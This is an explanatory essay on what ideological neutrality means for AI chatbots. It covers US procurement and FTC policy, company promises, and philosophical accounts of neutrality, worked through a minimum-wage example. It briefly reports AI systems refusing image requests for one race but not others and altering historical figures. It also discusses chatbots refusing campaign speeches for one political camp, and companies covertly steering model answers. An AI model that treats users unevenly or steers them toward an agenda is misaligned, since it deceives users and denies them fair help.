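# Ideological neutrality in AI systems: why balanced and centrist answers are not automatically neutral

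## What governments and companies ask for when they ask for neutral AI

Ideological neutrality, or political neutrality, means not favouring one political outlook over others. Since 2025 the United States government has required the AI systems it buys to be neutral, and the largest American AI companies promise all their chatbot users something similar. They do not all mean the same thing by neutrality, and much of the disagreement over whether a given system is biased is about what counts as favouring an outlook.

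*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and estimated that, in the week before the 2024 general election, as many as 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, asked AI for information relevant to their vote. Any slant in a chatbot's answers reaches users of every party, in conversations that nobody else reads, whereas a slanted newspaper mostly reaches readers who chose it.

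Suppose the legal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, one large party wants $17, its rival wants no change, and a user asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should be raised. The chatbot could decline, explaining that it stays out of political debates. It could give a case for a rise and a case against, at similar length, and stop there. It could propose a compromise, perhaps $12, phased in over four years. Or it could recommend a particular policy and give its reasons.

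None of these answers is completely neutral. The refusal takes no side, but it doesn't help the user, and people of different politics would disagree about which topics are too political to discuss. The two-sided answer, which gives the case for and against, is more helpful, but it leaves out the views of people who want to abolish the minimum wage or replace it with a wage subsidy. The $12 reply is a centrist answer. It takes a position between those of the main camps, and the people who hold that position are a political group like any other. The recommendation also takes a position, but it gives its reasons, so a reader who worries more about lost jobs than about low pay can see exactly where they disagree with it.

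The reply a user gets depends on how people built and set up the chatbot. The chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a request. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts, arguments, vocabulary and the proportions in which people have expressed different views. They then use example answers and ratings of the model's attempts to adjust its behaviour to what they want. The company that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. Finally, the user types a prompt, and its wording also affects the reply. A question about "a living wage" may well draw a different reply from one about "government price controls on labour". A political lean can enter at any of these points. Even if a developer never thinks about the minimum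 wage, the model will have a default answer on it, meaning the answer it gives when nobody has told it which stance to take.

### The executive order and the budget office memorandum

The federal demand for neutral AI starts with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It does not regulate the private market, but it allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order names one such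 dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The second principle also says that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily find out about them. The word "intentionally" excludes any slant that a model picks up from its training text without anyone planning it. The exception for judgments that users can find out about allows even more, because the order tells the budget office to let vendors comply through disclosure, for instance by publishing the system prompt or evaluation results. On that reading, a company could sell the government a model with a political outlook as long as it disclosed that outlook where users could easily find it, though an official who disliked the model might still invoke the broader wording about dogma.

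The White House offered three incidents as grounds for the order. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, in the images it made. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The altered images were inaccurate. The selective refusal failed the test of even treatment, which means handling requests from or about opposing groups by the same standard of help, care and tone. Only the reply about misgendering was an opinion on a moral question. All three incidents offended the American right, as did the one dogma named in the order, so the drafters may have had only one direction of bias in mind, though the binding words apply equally to a slant towards the right.

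On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and purchasing, told agencies how to carry out the order. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, for any use, with an exemption for national security systems. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

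An agency that wants more assurance can request the system prompts, particularly the instructions for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". It can ask what the safety filters block and whether the vendor altered the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought set no passing score for any of this and did not define "neutral", so the agency has to form its own judgment from the documents it receives. The contract must still make the relevant requirements a condition of payment and allow termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

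Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### What happened to the wording in contracts

The principles proved hard to turn into an enforceable contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, issued one draft in March 2026 and another in June. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its model met the principles, but the June draft removed that qualifier. The June draft also replaced the mention of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) with a list of ways ideology might enter a system,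 including the choice of training data, later adjustment of the model, the documents a system looks up before answering, and the system prompt. The government could also run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to show the contractor in advance.

On August 3, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups asked GSA to remove the principles. They objected that the draft relied on ideas such as "objectivity" and "scientific inquiry" without explaining how a developer should implement or measure them, which left officials free to decide afterwards who had complied. This is a strong objection to the June draft. A vendor facing an undefined standard and an undisclosed test has little to go on except its guess about what the current administration likes, and it would face the same pressure under an administration of either party.

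GSA then weakened the clause, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA Issued an AI Acquisition Policy for New Contracts*. The final version mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. The government kept the right to run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. The clause therefore keeps nearly all of the truth-seeking principle in a milder form, but neutrality remains mainly as something officials may test for. It took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, a policy that applies at once while the agency prepares a regulation. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026),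 told contractors to expect the formal rulemaking afterwards.

The older vocabulary is still in use elsewhere in government. On October 23, *Pentagon Issues Guidance on AI Procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported a memo to the Defense Department's acquisition leaders supporting both the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives.

### The consumer protection proposal

Procurement rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy for any company that markets an AI system. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the existing federal ban on deceptive business practices to those companies. The Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments and gave the public until July 31 to submit them (FTC, 2026). At the end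 of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal. Even a final version would be guidance on how the Commission reads the law, not a new rule, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) describes deception as a material representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. AI companies advertise their products as sources of useful and objective answers, and the Commission holds that they imply this even when they don't advertise it, because people use these tools to learn things and solve problems. By this reasoning, a company misleads its customers if it deliberately steers its model towards some other goal without telling anyone. Inside Privacy's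 *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that honest errors arising from the technology's limitations generally raise no such concern. A company can also protect itself with a clear disclosure, but it must be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

In a passage quoted by the think tank TechFreedom (2026), the Commission's draft pairs "accuracy and neutrality" as though customers who expect one also expect the other. IAPP's *A View from DC* pointed out that accuracy might mean that a model faithfully reflects its training data, skewed or not, or that the data should reflect the world as closely as possible. If most of the text about minimum wages in a training set came from campaign groups on one side, a developer who corrected for that would reduce accuracy in the first sense and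 improve it in the second. The same issue arises in the Commission's own example, which suggests that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act may push AI companies to steer outputs away from what users expect, because it can make them liable for discriminatory outcomes. Whether a correction removes a distortion or adds one depends on the baseline, the state of affairs or set of views from which a departure counts as bias.

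None of these texts would settle the minimum wage example, and a lawyer could defend all four answers. The refusal contains no ideological judgment, though GSA's March draft might have prohibited it. Pullin and colleagues recorded that the draft barred a system from withholding output because of the vendor's discretionary policies, a bar GSA removed in June. The answer that gives the case for and against looks safe if its facts are accurate. The compromise and the recommendation both contain judgments, but a user who asks what "should" happen has arguably prompted one, and the executive order permits prompted judgments. If the vendor published an instruction to favour compromise figures, the exception for disclosure would help it with both the order and the consumer agency.

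### What the companies have promised

AI companies state different goals for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public rulebook for model behavior, tells models to assume an objective point of view by default and never to steer a user in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants its model to be even-handed and wants people across the political spectrum to see it as fair. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said its goal was to remove bias and make sure that Llama could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". xAI presents its chatbot Grok as seeking truth above all, and in July 2025 its published system prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

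A single system could keep one of these promises and break another. Meta's promise is about presentation, xAI's is about evidence, OpenAI's is about the model's aims, and Anthropic's depends partly on what its readers think. The companies have since built tests around some of these ideas, and the tests differ in the same ways.

### Five ideas that travel together

Five ideas appear in the official texts and company promises. Neutrality is not favouring one political outlook over others. Balance is giving competing positions comparable space and care. Centrism is taking a position between the main camps. Accuracy is fitting the evidence and being honest about how strong it is. Absence of opinion is giving no verdict of one's own. A good reply may have several of these at once, which is probably why people switch from one word to another, but for any two of them, a reply can have one without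 the other.

| Pair | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| Neutrality and balance | Asked when Congress first set a federal minimum wage, a chatbot answers "1938". This favours nobody, and there is no second side to present. |
| Neutrality and centrism | "$12 an hour" sits between the parties. It favours moderates over those who want $17 and those who want no legal minimum. |
| Neutrality and accuracy | A chatbot corrects one party's false claims about wages and lets the other party's pass. Every correction is true. |
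| Neutrality and absence of opinion | A chatbot gives no view on the minimum wage, but writes a campaign speech for a rise and declines to write one against. |
| Balance and centrism | One paragraph argues for $17 and an equal paragraph argues for abolition. Nothing in the answer comes from the centre. |
| Balance and accuracy | An answer gives equal space to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism. The evidence is not equal. |
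| Balance and absence of opinion | An answer sets out both cases on the minimum wage with equal care, then recommends a rise. |
| Centrism and accuracy | One party puts a programme's cost at $2 billion and the other at $10 billion. The accounts show $10 billion; the chatbot answers $6 billion. |
| Centrism and absence of opinion | "A modest rise would be best" is a moderate view, and it is a view. |
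| Accuracy and absence of opinion | A chatbot refuses to take a position on wages, then misstates the current legal minimum. |

In the case of vaccines and autism, the two principles in the federal texts can conflict, because an answer that follows the evidence will please one camp more than the other. No single reply from the selective speechwriter would reveal its fault. A user who received the speech would be satisfied, and a user who was refused might assume the refusal was a general policy, so only someone who sent both requests and compared the results would notice. The preference in the $12 answer is visible in the answer itself, though the developer may have been sincerely trying to avoid one. "Favouring" covers all of these cases, and a developer could remove one kind from a system while leaving the others in place.

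## Neutral in aim, in reasons, in treatment or in effect

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' outlooks, and they too found that "favouring" can mean several things. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, complained that most of them seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, while there is much confusion about what it is. The outlooks they discuss are usually conceptions of the good, which are views of what makes a life worth living, such as a religious faith or a devotion to art. In the liberal tradition, a neutral state may collect taxes and run schools, but it does not take sides on which of these lives is best.

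A state cannot stay out of a dispute about the minimum wage as it can stay out of one about prayer, because it must either set a legal minimum or have none. A chatbot does not set wages, so it is freer than a government to be neutral about them. The philosophers' definitions fit a chatbot fairly well if "political outlook" replaces "conception of the good".

### Four definitions

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) describes a state that has certain intentions and adopts a policy, which then has effects. Neutrality could be a property of the intentions, the policy or the effects. Intentions include both what the state is trying to bring about and why it thinks that worth doing, so there are four definitions of neutrality.

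A state violates *neutrality of aim* when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) gave this as one meaning of neutrality. In this sense, a neutral state does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine, or full view of life and morality, over another. Rawls thought that a liberal state could achieve this but could not make its policies affect all doctrines equally.

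A state violates *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Charles Larmore, who considers principles neutral if people can justify them without appealing to the contested views of the good life they happen to hold. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but not always. Suppose a company tuned its chatbot to help one party win because that party had promised lower taxes on data centres. The company would violate neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification, because its reason would not involve a judgment about the value of the party's outlook.

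A state violates *neutrality of effect* when its policy, compared with an appropriate baseline, makes one conception of the good more or less successful and the state does nothing to offset the difference. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier to put into practice. For a view about wages, success could be measured by the number of users who come to hold it or by its chances of becoming law. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) uses a strict version of this idea. In Raz's main sense, people are neutral only if they could affect the fortunes of the parties, help or hinder them equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. If a chatbot happened to persuade equal numbers of users in each direction without anyone at the company planning it, Raz would call the result "by-product neutrality".

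*Neutrality of treatment* is Patten's own proposal. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. Patten compares a philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money with one who gives each project whatever will bring them to the same level of success. The first practises neutrality of treatment. Similarly, a town that opens a field to any team treats softball and cricket players alike, even if it has too few cricketers for a game.

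Patten proposed this definition because the others seemed wrong when applied to familiar cases. Legislators might make the majority religion official only to strengthen the government's authority, without any opinion on whether the religion was true. Their aim and their justification would both count as neutral, yet most people would call an official church plain favouritism. A company could similarly tune its chatbot towards the majority's opinions because the majority buys more subscriptions.

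Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, since hardly any policy satisfies it. Patten takes this point from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), among others. When people are free to choose how to live, dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers. When everyone has a fair share of income, people with expensive tastes find them harder to satisfy. Few liberals think the state owes anyone compensation for this, so few can really believe in a general duty to equalize effects.

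### What the definitions imply for the minimum wage replies

Suppose a developer is considering the four replies to the minimum wage question and wants only to keep customers of all political views and give them something useful.

| Reply | Aim | Justification | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral, if the chatbot also declines comparable questions that matter to other camps | Probably leaves users' views where they were, which may suit whoever is ahead |
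| Case for and case against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral between the two large parties, but not towards people who want abolition or a wage subsidy | Depends on which case readers find more convincing |
| Compromise of $12 | Neutral | Not neutral, if the figure rests on a contested view of how to weigh pay against jobs | Not neutral, because moderates get an endorsement | Probably draws users towards $12 |
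| Recommendation with reasons | Neutral | Neutral only if the reasons are ones that every camp accepts | Not neutral, because one camp gets an endorsement | Probably draws users towards the recommended policy |

All four replies are neutral in aim only because of what the example assumes about the developer. If a developer content with $7.25 had chosen to refuse in the hope that people would stop thinking about wages, the refusal would not be neutral in aim, even with the same wording. The federal order's ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments mostly concerns this kind of neutrality.

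The recommendation can be neutral in its justification if the parties share a goal. Suppose both parties say they want to raise the total earnings of low-paid workers and disagree only about how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate. A chatbot could start from the shared goal, look at the employment studies and recommend a figure without relying on any contested value. The figure would please one party and annoy the other, but the reasons for it would still be neutral in Larmore's sense. If the parties instead disagreed about whether one worker's higher pay can make up for another's lost job, employment data could not make the recommendation neutral.

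Neutrality of treatment is difficult to judge from a single reply, and more than one kind of product can satisfy it. Patten describes three strategies for a state. It can stay out of an activity, provide something useful to everybody, such as a fire service, or help each group separately, as a town does when it builds a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. A chatbot could likewise decline all questions about wage policy, supply only facts that every camp can use, or write a good speech for anyone who asks. A company would have to choose between these on other grounds, such as usefulness.

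A developer aiming for neutral treatment would also have to decide whether to treat users or opinions equally. A chatbot that recommends a rise, but writes an equally good speech for a user who opposes one, treats its users alike and their opinions differently. A philanthropist can count money, but a developer has to decide what to equalize, such as length, warmth, the number of warnings or the quality of the arguments. Quality is the most difficult of these. If the developer measures it by how many readers each speech persuades, neutrality of treatment becomes neutrality of effect, and the distinction Patten was trying to preserve is lost. Expert judges could grade the speeches without considering whom they persuaded, though the judges will have political views too.

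Nobody has to choose just one definition. Tahzib (2019) defends a pluralist account in which consequences, justifications and intentions all matter. That seems reasonable for both a state and a chatbot, but it means that a change can make a system more neutral in one respect and less neutral in another. For instance, replacing a chatbot's recommendation with a refusal treats the camps more equally, but it may increase the advantage of whichever camp's position is already law.

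### The baseline problem

A reply's effect on opinion depends on what opinion would otherwise have been. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about raising the minimum wage. Before reading the answer, 60 favour a rise, and afterwards 58 do. If they had used a search engine instead, 64 would have favoured it, and if they had spent a week reading the research, 52 would have. The same answer therefore moved opinion against a rise by two people compared with their earlier views and by six compared with the search engine, but towards a rise by six compared with a week of reading.

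In *The Partial Constitution*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1993) argued that American judges use the status quo as a baseline, treating it as neutral and just and any departure from it as partisan. This baseline includes the existing distribution of property, income, legal rights and even preferences. But law helped to produce that distribution, so a judge who starts from it has already made a political choice. Sunstein accepted that the status quo can be right, but argued that a government needs reasons to keep it as well as to change it.

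The minimum wage is one of the standard cases. According to Sunstein's *Reply* (2003), the Supreme Court held between 1905 and 1937 that the states' general power to regulate did not include requiring minimum wages or maximum hours. Sunstein connected this to the Court's use of the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract, as a baseline for questioning legislation. Against that baseline, a minimum wage looks like interference in a private bargain.

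In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. In the excerpt reprinted by the National Constitution Center, the Court reasoned that when employers pay less than a living wage, taxpayers make up the rest, which is "in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers". Having no minimum wage had been the neutral starting point, but it now looked like public support for employers.

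Historians and lawyers have disputed parts of this account. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) challenged the claims in Sunstein's earlier article, "Lochner's Legacy", that the judges saw the common law as part of nature and were trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Sunstein conceded that his article was not legal history, but held that Bernstein's picture was incomplete. The dispute matters little for the question of neutrality, because one can accept that the absence of a law is no more neutral than a law without knowing what the judges of 1905 had in mind.

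*Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's 1994 review of Sunstein's book, raises a more serious objection. Bennett complained that "status quo neutrality" kept changing its meaning. Sometimes it meant respect for common-law property, which is a definite idea, and sometimes it seemed to mean little more than a widely held belief that Sunstein rejected. Sunstein's appeal to "reason" also did not settle which baseline should replace the status quo. Sunstein himself defended private property, arguing that people need stable expectations to plan and to be independent of the state. Bennett is right that exposing one baseline as political does not supply a neutral one. A person who rejects the present law as a baseline still has to argue for another, and opponents can show that it is political too.

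A chatbot's choice of words can also imply a baseline. Describing a rise to $17 as a cost imposed on employers compares it with current law, while describing an unchanged $7.25 as a pay cut because prices have gone up compares it with past purchasing power. Both descriptions can be accurate. A careful writer could give both, or state the comparison openly with a phrase such as "compared with today's law" or "compared with what $7.25 used to buy". The writer is still choosing a baseline, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

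### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Iwasa concludes that political neutrality is almost impossible in practice and has no neutral philosophical foundation. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models.

1. Every possible response to a political question, including silence, affects the dispute or takes some position in it.
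2. Doing nothing helps the stronger side.
3. A view midway between the camps is itself a political view.
4. Neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.
5. Nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
6. So a model cannot be truly neutral.

The claim that every response has an effect is plausible. Harvard Magazine's *Cass Sunstein on the constitution in the 21st century* (2014) gives Sunstein's example of a cafeteria, where putting apples or Fritos at the front of the line changes which snack sells better. The manager has to put something at the front. Similarly, any policy that a chatbot with millions of users follows on wage questions will probably change a few minds compared with some other policy. But a manager who swaps the apples and the Fritos every morning treats them alike, whatever the students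 buy, and need not have any view about snacks. The fact that every arrangement has effects shows only that neutrality cannot mean having no effect.

Fisher and colleagues also make the stronger claim that taking some kind of position is unavoidable on any political topic. This is true only if a position on whether to answer counts as one. A chatbot that declines to discuss the minimum wage takes a position on what chatbots should do, and supporters of a $17 minimum and of a $7.25 minimum could both agree with that position.

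The claim that silence helps the stronger side has a longer history. Iwasa retells an example that Raz borrowed from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel, and each asks their father for support. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Fisher and colleagues cite Iwasa when they argue that inaction cannot be neutral, but the example supports a weaker claim. Raz used it to show that neutrality and fairness are different. The father may well be neutral, but his neutrality is unfair to the younger child. People who object to silence tend to overlook that the older child also wins if the father gives both children equal help. Any objection to silence in this case therefore applies equally to an answer that gives both sides the same assistance.

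Another of Raz's examples better supports the claim that doing nothing can fail to be neutral. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. It might have been able to supply a commodity that one of them lacked and the other had in plenty. If withholding the commodity hindered the country that needed it, then Uruguay was not neutral, but most people would say that starting to send it would have ended Uruguay's neutrality.

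Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that the two countries went to war with rational expectations about their suppliers, and that Uruguay did not hinder them by failing to send supplies they had not counted on. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions. They do, but that makes Sadurski's test uncertain rather than useless. By this test, a chatbot's refusal to provide political information took nothing away from people when few relied on chatbots for it. As more people come to expect an answer, a refusal becomes more like cutting off a regular supply.

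It is also unclear which side is stronger. In the minimum wage example, the side that wants no change has the law in its favour, but the side that wants a rise might have more voters, and a third group might have more money for advertising. If a referendum on a rise is a week away and polls show it passing easily, a chatbot's silence probably helps the people who want to change the law. Fisher and colleagues point to writing on racism in the United States and on wars between unequal countries, where it is clear who holds the power. It is often less clear in ordinary party politics, and users who get no answer from a chatbot can usually find one elsewhere. The claim that silence favours the stronger side is best taken as a warning that applies in some disputes. Both the strength of each side and the effect of silence can be investigated.

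Even where the warning is justified, it concerns effects. A chatbot that declines all comparable questions from all camps still treats them alike, and its developer need not want the stronger side to win. The claims about universal effects and about silence therefore rule out neutrality of effect, or at least a perfect form of it, but not neutrality of aim, justification or treatment. Iwasa avoids this reply by adopting Raz's strict definition and dismissing the looser ideas of Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, another liberal philosopher, as "no more than rhetoric", but does little to defend this choice about how to use the word. Fisher and colleagues quote Rawls's definition, which concerns what the state intends, but then argue against neutrality partly by pointing to the effects of inaction.

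The claim that a midway view is a political view is true, but it rules out only one way of trying to be neutral.

The objection about values is more serious because it applies to every version of neutrality. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argued that neutral politics has no neutral justification, because anyone who defends it is defending one conception of politics against rivals such as theocracy. Rawls accepted much of this. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he granted that people who want fundamental political questions decided by the whole truth as they see it "will of course reject the idea of public reason", his name for arguing about such questions in terms that all citizens could share.

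Patten argues that neutrality does not need a neutral foundation. He calls it a "downstream" value because it follows from other values in particular circumstances. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden, and that motive would not make it any less neutral between the two. People can also reach neutrality from different starting points. In *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, Rudisill finds instructive parallels between Rawls's defence of state neutrality and John Stuart Mill's, although Mill's liberalism rests openly on substantive values. A company might want its chatbot to be neutral because it respects its users' judgment or because it wants their money, and the chatbot could behave the same way in either case.

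This is a good answer, but it limits what neutrality can cover. Patten's own reason for neutrality is that everyone should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the pursuit of the life they actually want. A state that is neutral for this reason does not have to be neutral towards a movement that would deny others that opportunity. A chatbot built on the same principle could treat minimum wages of $7.25 and $17 alike, but not a proposal to take the vote away from low-paid workers. Someone has to draw that line, and people whose views fall outside it will say, correctly, that the system is not neutral towards them. Perry's objection therefore defeats only the idea that neutrality can extend to every view.

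Verifying neutrality is a more practical than philosophical problem, since a system can be neutral even if nobody can prove it. Intentions are hard to establish, though courts and employers routinely judge them from documents and conduct. Effects on opinion are hard to measure, but researchers can run experiments. Treatment is the easiest to check, by comparing a chatbot's replies to matching requests.

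Fisher and colleagues add the technical argument that biases enter through training data and human ratings, and that a model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so it could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation. These are good reasons to distrust a company that calls its model perfectly neutral, but they only make sense if there is a standard of neutrality that systems can fail to meet.

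### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues propose that developers approximate neutrality even though they cannot fully achieve it, quoting Raz's remark that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Iwasa reads the same book as showing that neutrality between conceptions of the good cannot even be approximated. The two readings may be compatible, since it could make sense to compare how much help each side gets in a quarrel between two parties, but not to extend that comparison to every way of life in a country.

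Whether it makes sense to approximate an ideal depends on why the ideal is impossible. Nobody can draw a perfect circle, but anyone can see that one drawing is rounder than another. By contrast, there is no largest whole number, so a billion is no closer to it than ten. Developers can get closer to complete neutrality if it is impossible only because real systems always miss the target slightly, but getting closer has no meaning if nobody can say what the target is.

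Even with a defined target, the result depends on how one measures distance. Iwasa imagines a state that supplies a single good. One citizen wants −4 units of it and another wants 6, so by supplying 1 the state misses both wishes by 5. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three wishes. Iwasa observes that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying an absurd quantity such as 1,000. It would then miss the three wishes by 1,004, 994 and 999, which are within about 1% of each other. But the gap between the largest and smallest miss would be 10, up from 5 when the state supplied 1. Supplying 1,000 is therefore more neutral than supplying 1 if one compares the misses by ratio, but less neutral if one subtracts them. Since 1,000 is useless to all three citizens, the example also shows that a system can become more neutral on some scale by getting worse for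 all its users.

Neutrality of treatment is the easiest kind to measure by degree in a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot refuses 12 of every 100 requests for a campaign speech from one camp and 2 of every 100 from the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. If an update reduces the refusals to 4 and 2, the gap falls to 2 points. A gap of zero would mean that the chatbot refuses both camps equally often, and checking this doesn't require guessing how anyone will vote. But if the same update also makes the first camp's speeches shorter, the developer has to weigh length against refusals, and two sensible people could rank the old and new versions differently. Effects can also be measured by degree once someone has chosen a baseline. Aim and justification are harder to quantify, though one can say loosely that a developer's motives were mostly innocent.

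### From states to companies

All of these definitions come from arguments about governments. Fisher and colleagues extend them to AI developers in a single sentence, stating that the abstract principles about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to private actors. This seems right about possibility, since equal treatment means the same thing whoever owns the system, but whether a company *ought* to be neutral is a separate question.

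Patten holds that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. His example is a town that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care for lacrosse still have to pay for it, which leaves them less to spend on the lives they want. A company that sells a chatbot with strong opinions takes no money from people who dislike it. Rawls similarly confined public reason to the public political forum, where it applies more strictly to judges than to others. It does not apply to the background culture of civil society, where churches and other associations may argue from their whole view of the world. An AI company seems to belong to that background culture.

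In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech because of the views it expresses, and private companies have free speech rights of their own. Fisher and colleagues count these rights among the reasons why neutrality may be undesirable, along with evidence that many people prefer models that share their opinions. If customers can choose between an outspoken chatbot and a reticent one, it is not obvious why both should be reticent. Other respected institutions also function without neutrality. *Teaching political philosophy and academic neutrality*, an article about whether university lecturers should hide their politics, argues that they should be impartial but need not be neutral.

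The case for holding companies to something like the state's standard rests on reach, influence and trust. Many voters already use chatbots for election information, and a few companies supply the most popular ones. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which conversations with slanted models changed people's political opinions. They also compare language models to the media, universities and government, which people often expect to be neutral because these institutions serve the public. Users can reject a chatbot for its slant only if they notice it, and a single answer may not reveal it.

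Of these reasons, trust seems the strongest. Reach alone does not create a duty of neutrality, since a newspaper with ten million readers may still endorse a candidate. But its readers know that it has an editorial page. If a company tells its customers that its chatbot favours nobody, they will be less on guard than newspaper readers, and the company has a duty to keep its promise. A rival that openly advertised a socialist or conservative chatbot would not have that duty, because it would have made no such promise. Influence gives even an outspoken company a reason to be honest about its outlook, because undisclosed persuasion takes away the choice that the free-market argument relies on.

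The state's duty of neutrality applies again when a government buys an AI system. A city that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about a wage referendum is spending everyone's taxes, as the town did on lacrosse, and residents who find the answers slanted still have to pay for them.

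## Answers that give two sides

A city that wants its chatbot to treat voters alike before a wage referendum will probably tell it to give the case for and against the increase. Voter guides and televised debates use the same format, and Meta promised it for Llama. Readers tend to accept two-sided answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed policies, and opposing sides approved of the two-sided answers almost equally.

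However, a two-sided answer is neutral only if the dispute suits the format. Whoever writes one assumes that:

1. there are exactly two positions;
2. both positions answer the same question;
3. each political camp holds the position that the answer gives it;
4. equal space is equal treatment.

A referendum nearly meets these conditions, because the ballot has one question and two possible answers. Most disputes that people bring to a chatbot fit the conditions less well.

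### More than two positions

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models can represent human disagreement, gives the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An answer that presents only the first and last groups leaves out the second-largest group and includes the smallest. Counting the people who want exemptions as supporters doesn't help much. Their main concern might be access for residents who have trouble walking, and a two-sided answer will probably present that concern as an opponents' argument against an expansion that these people want.

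Real disputes can have many more than two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Americans wrote down their own views on 15 political questions and voted on one another's statements. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and found three distinct views on trans rights, 19 on firing government workers, and an average of 9.6 per question. Some of these views are similar, and a coarser grouping would have produced fewer, but none of the 15 questions produced only two.

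A chatbot has to leave some views out, because few people want to read 19 paragraphs about the civil service. Stray and colleagues compare this to Wikipedia's editors excluding a position as "fringe", and they suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, the rule guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people whose views are similar enough. In a city of 100,000, an answer with room for four positions would have to represent every like-minded group of at least 25,000. With room for only two positions, the rule protects only groups of at least 50,000, or half the city. In the example of the car-free streets, neither of the smaller groups would be guaranteed representation.

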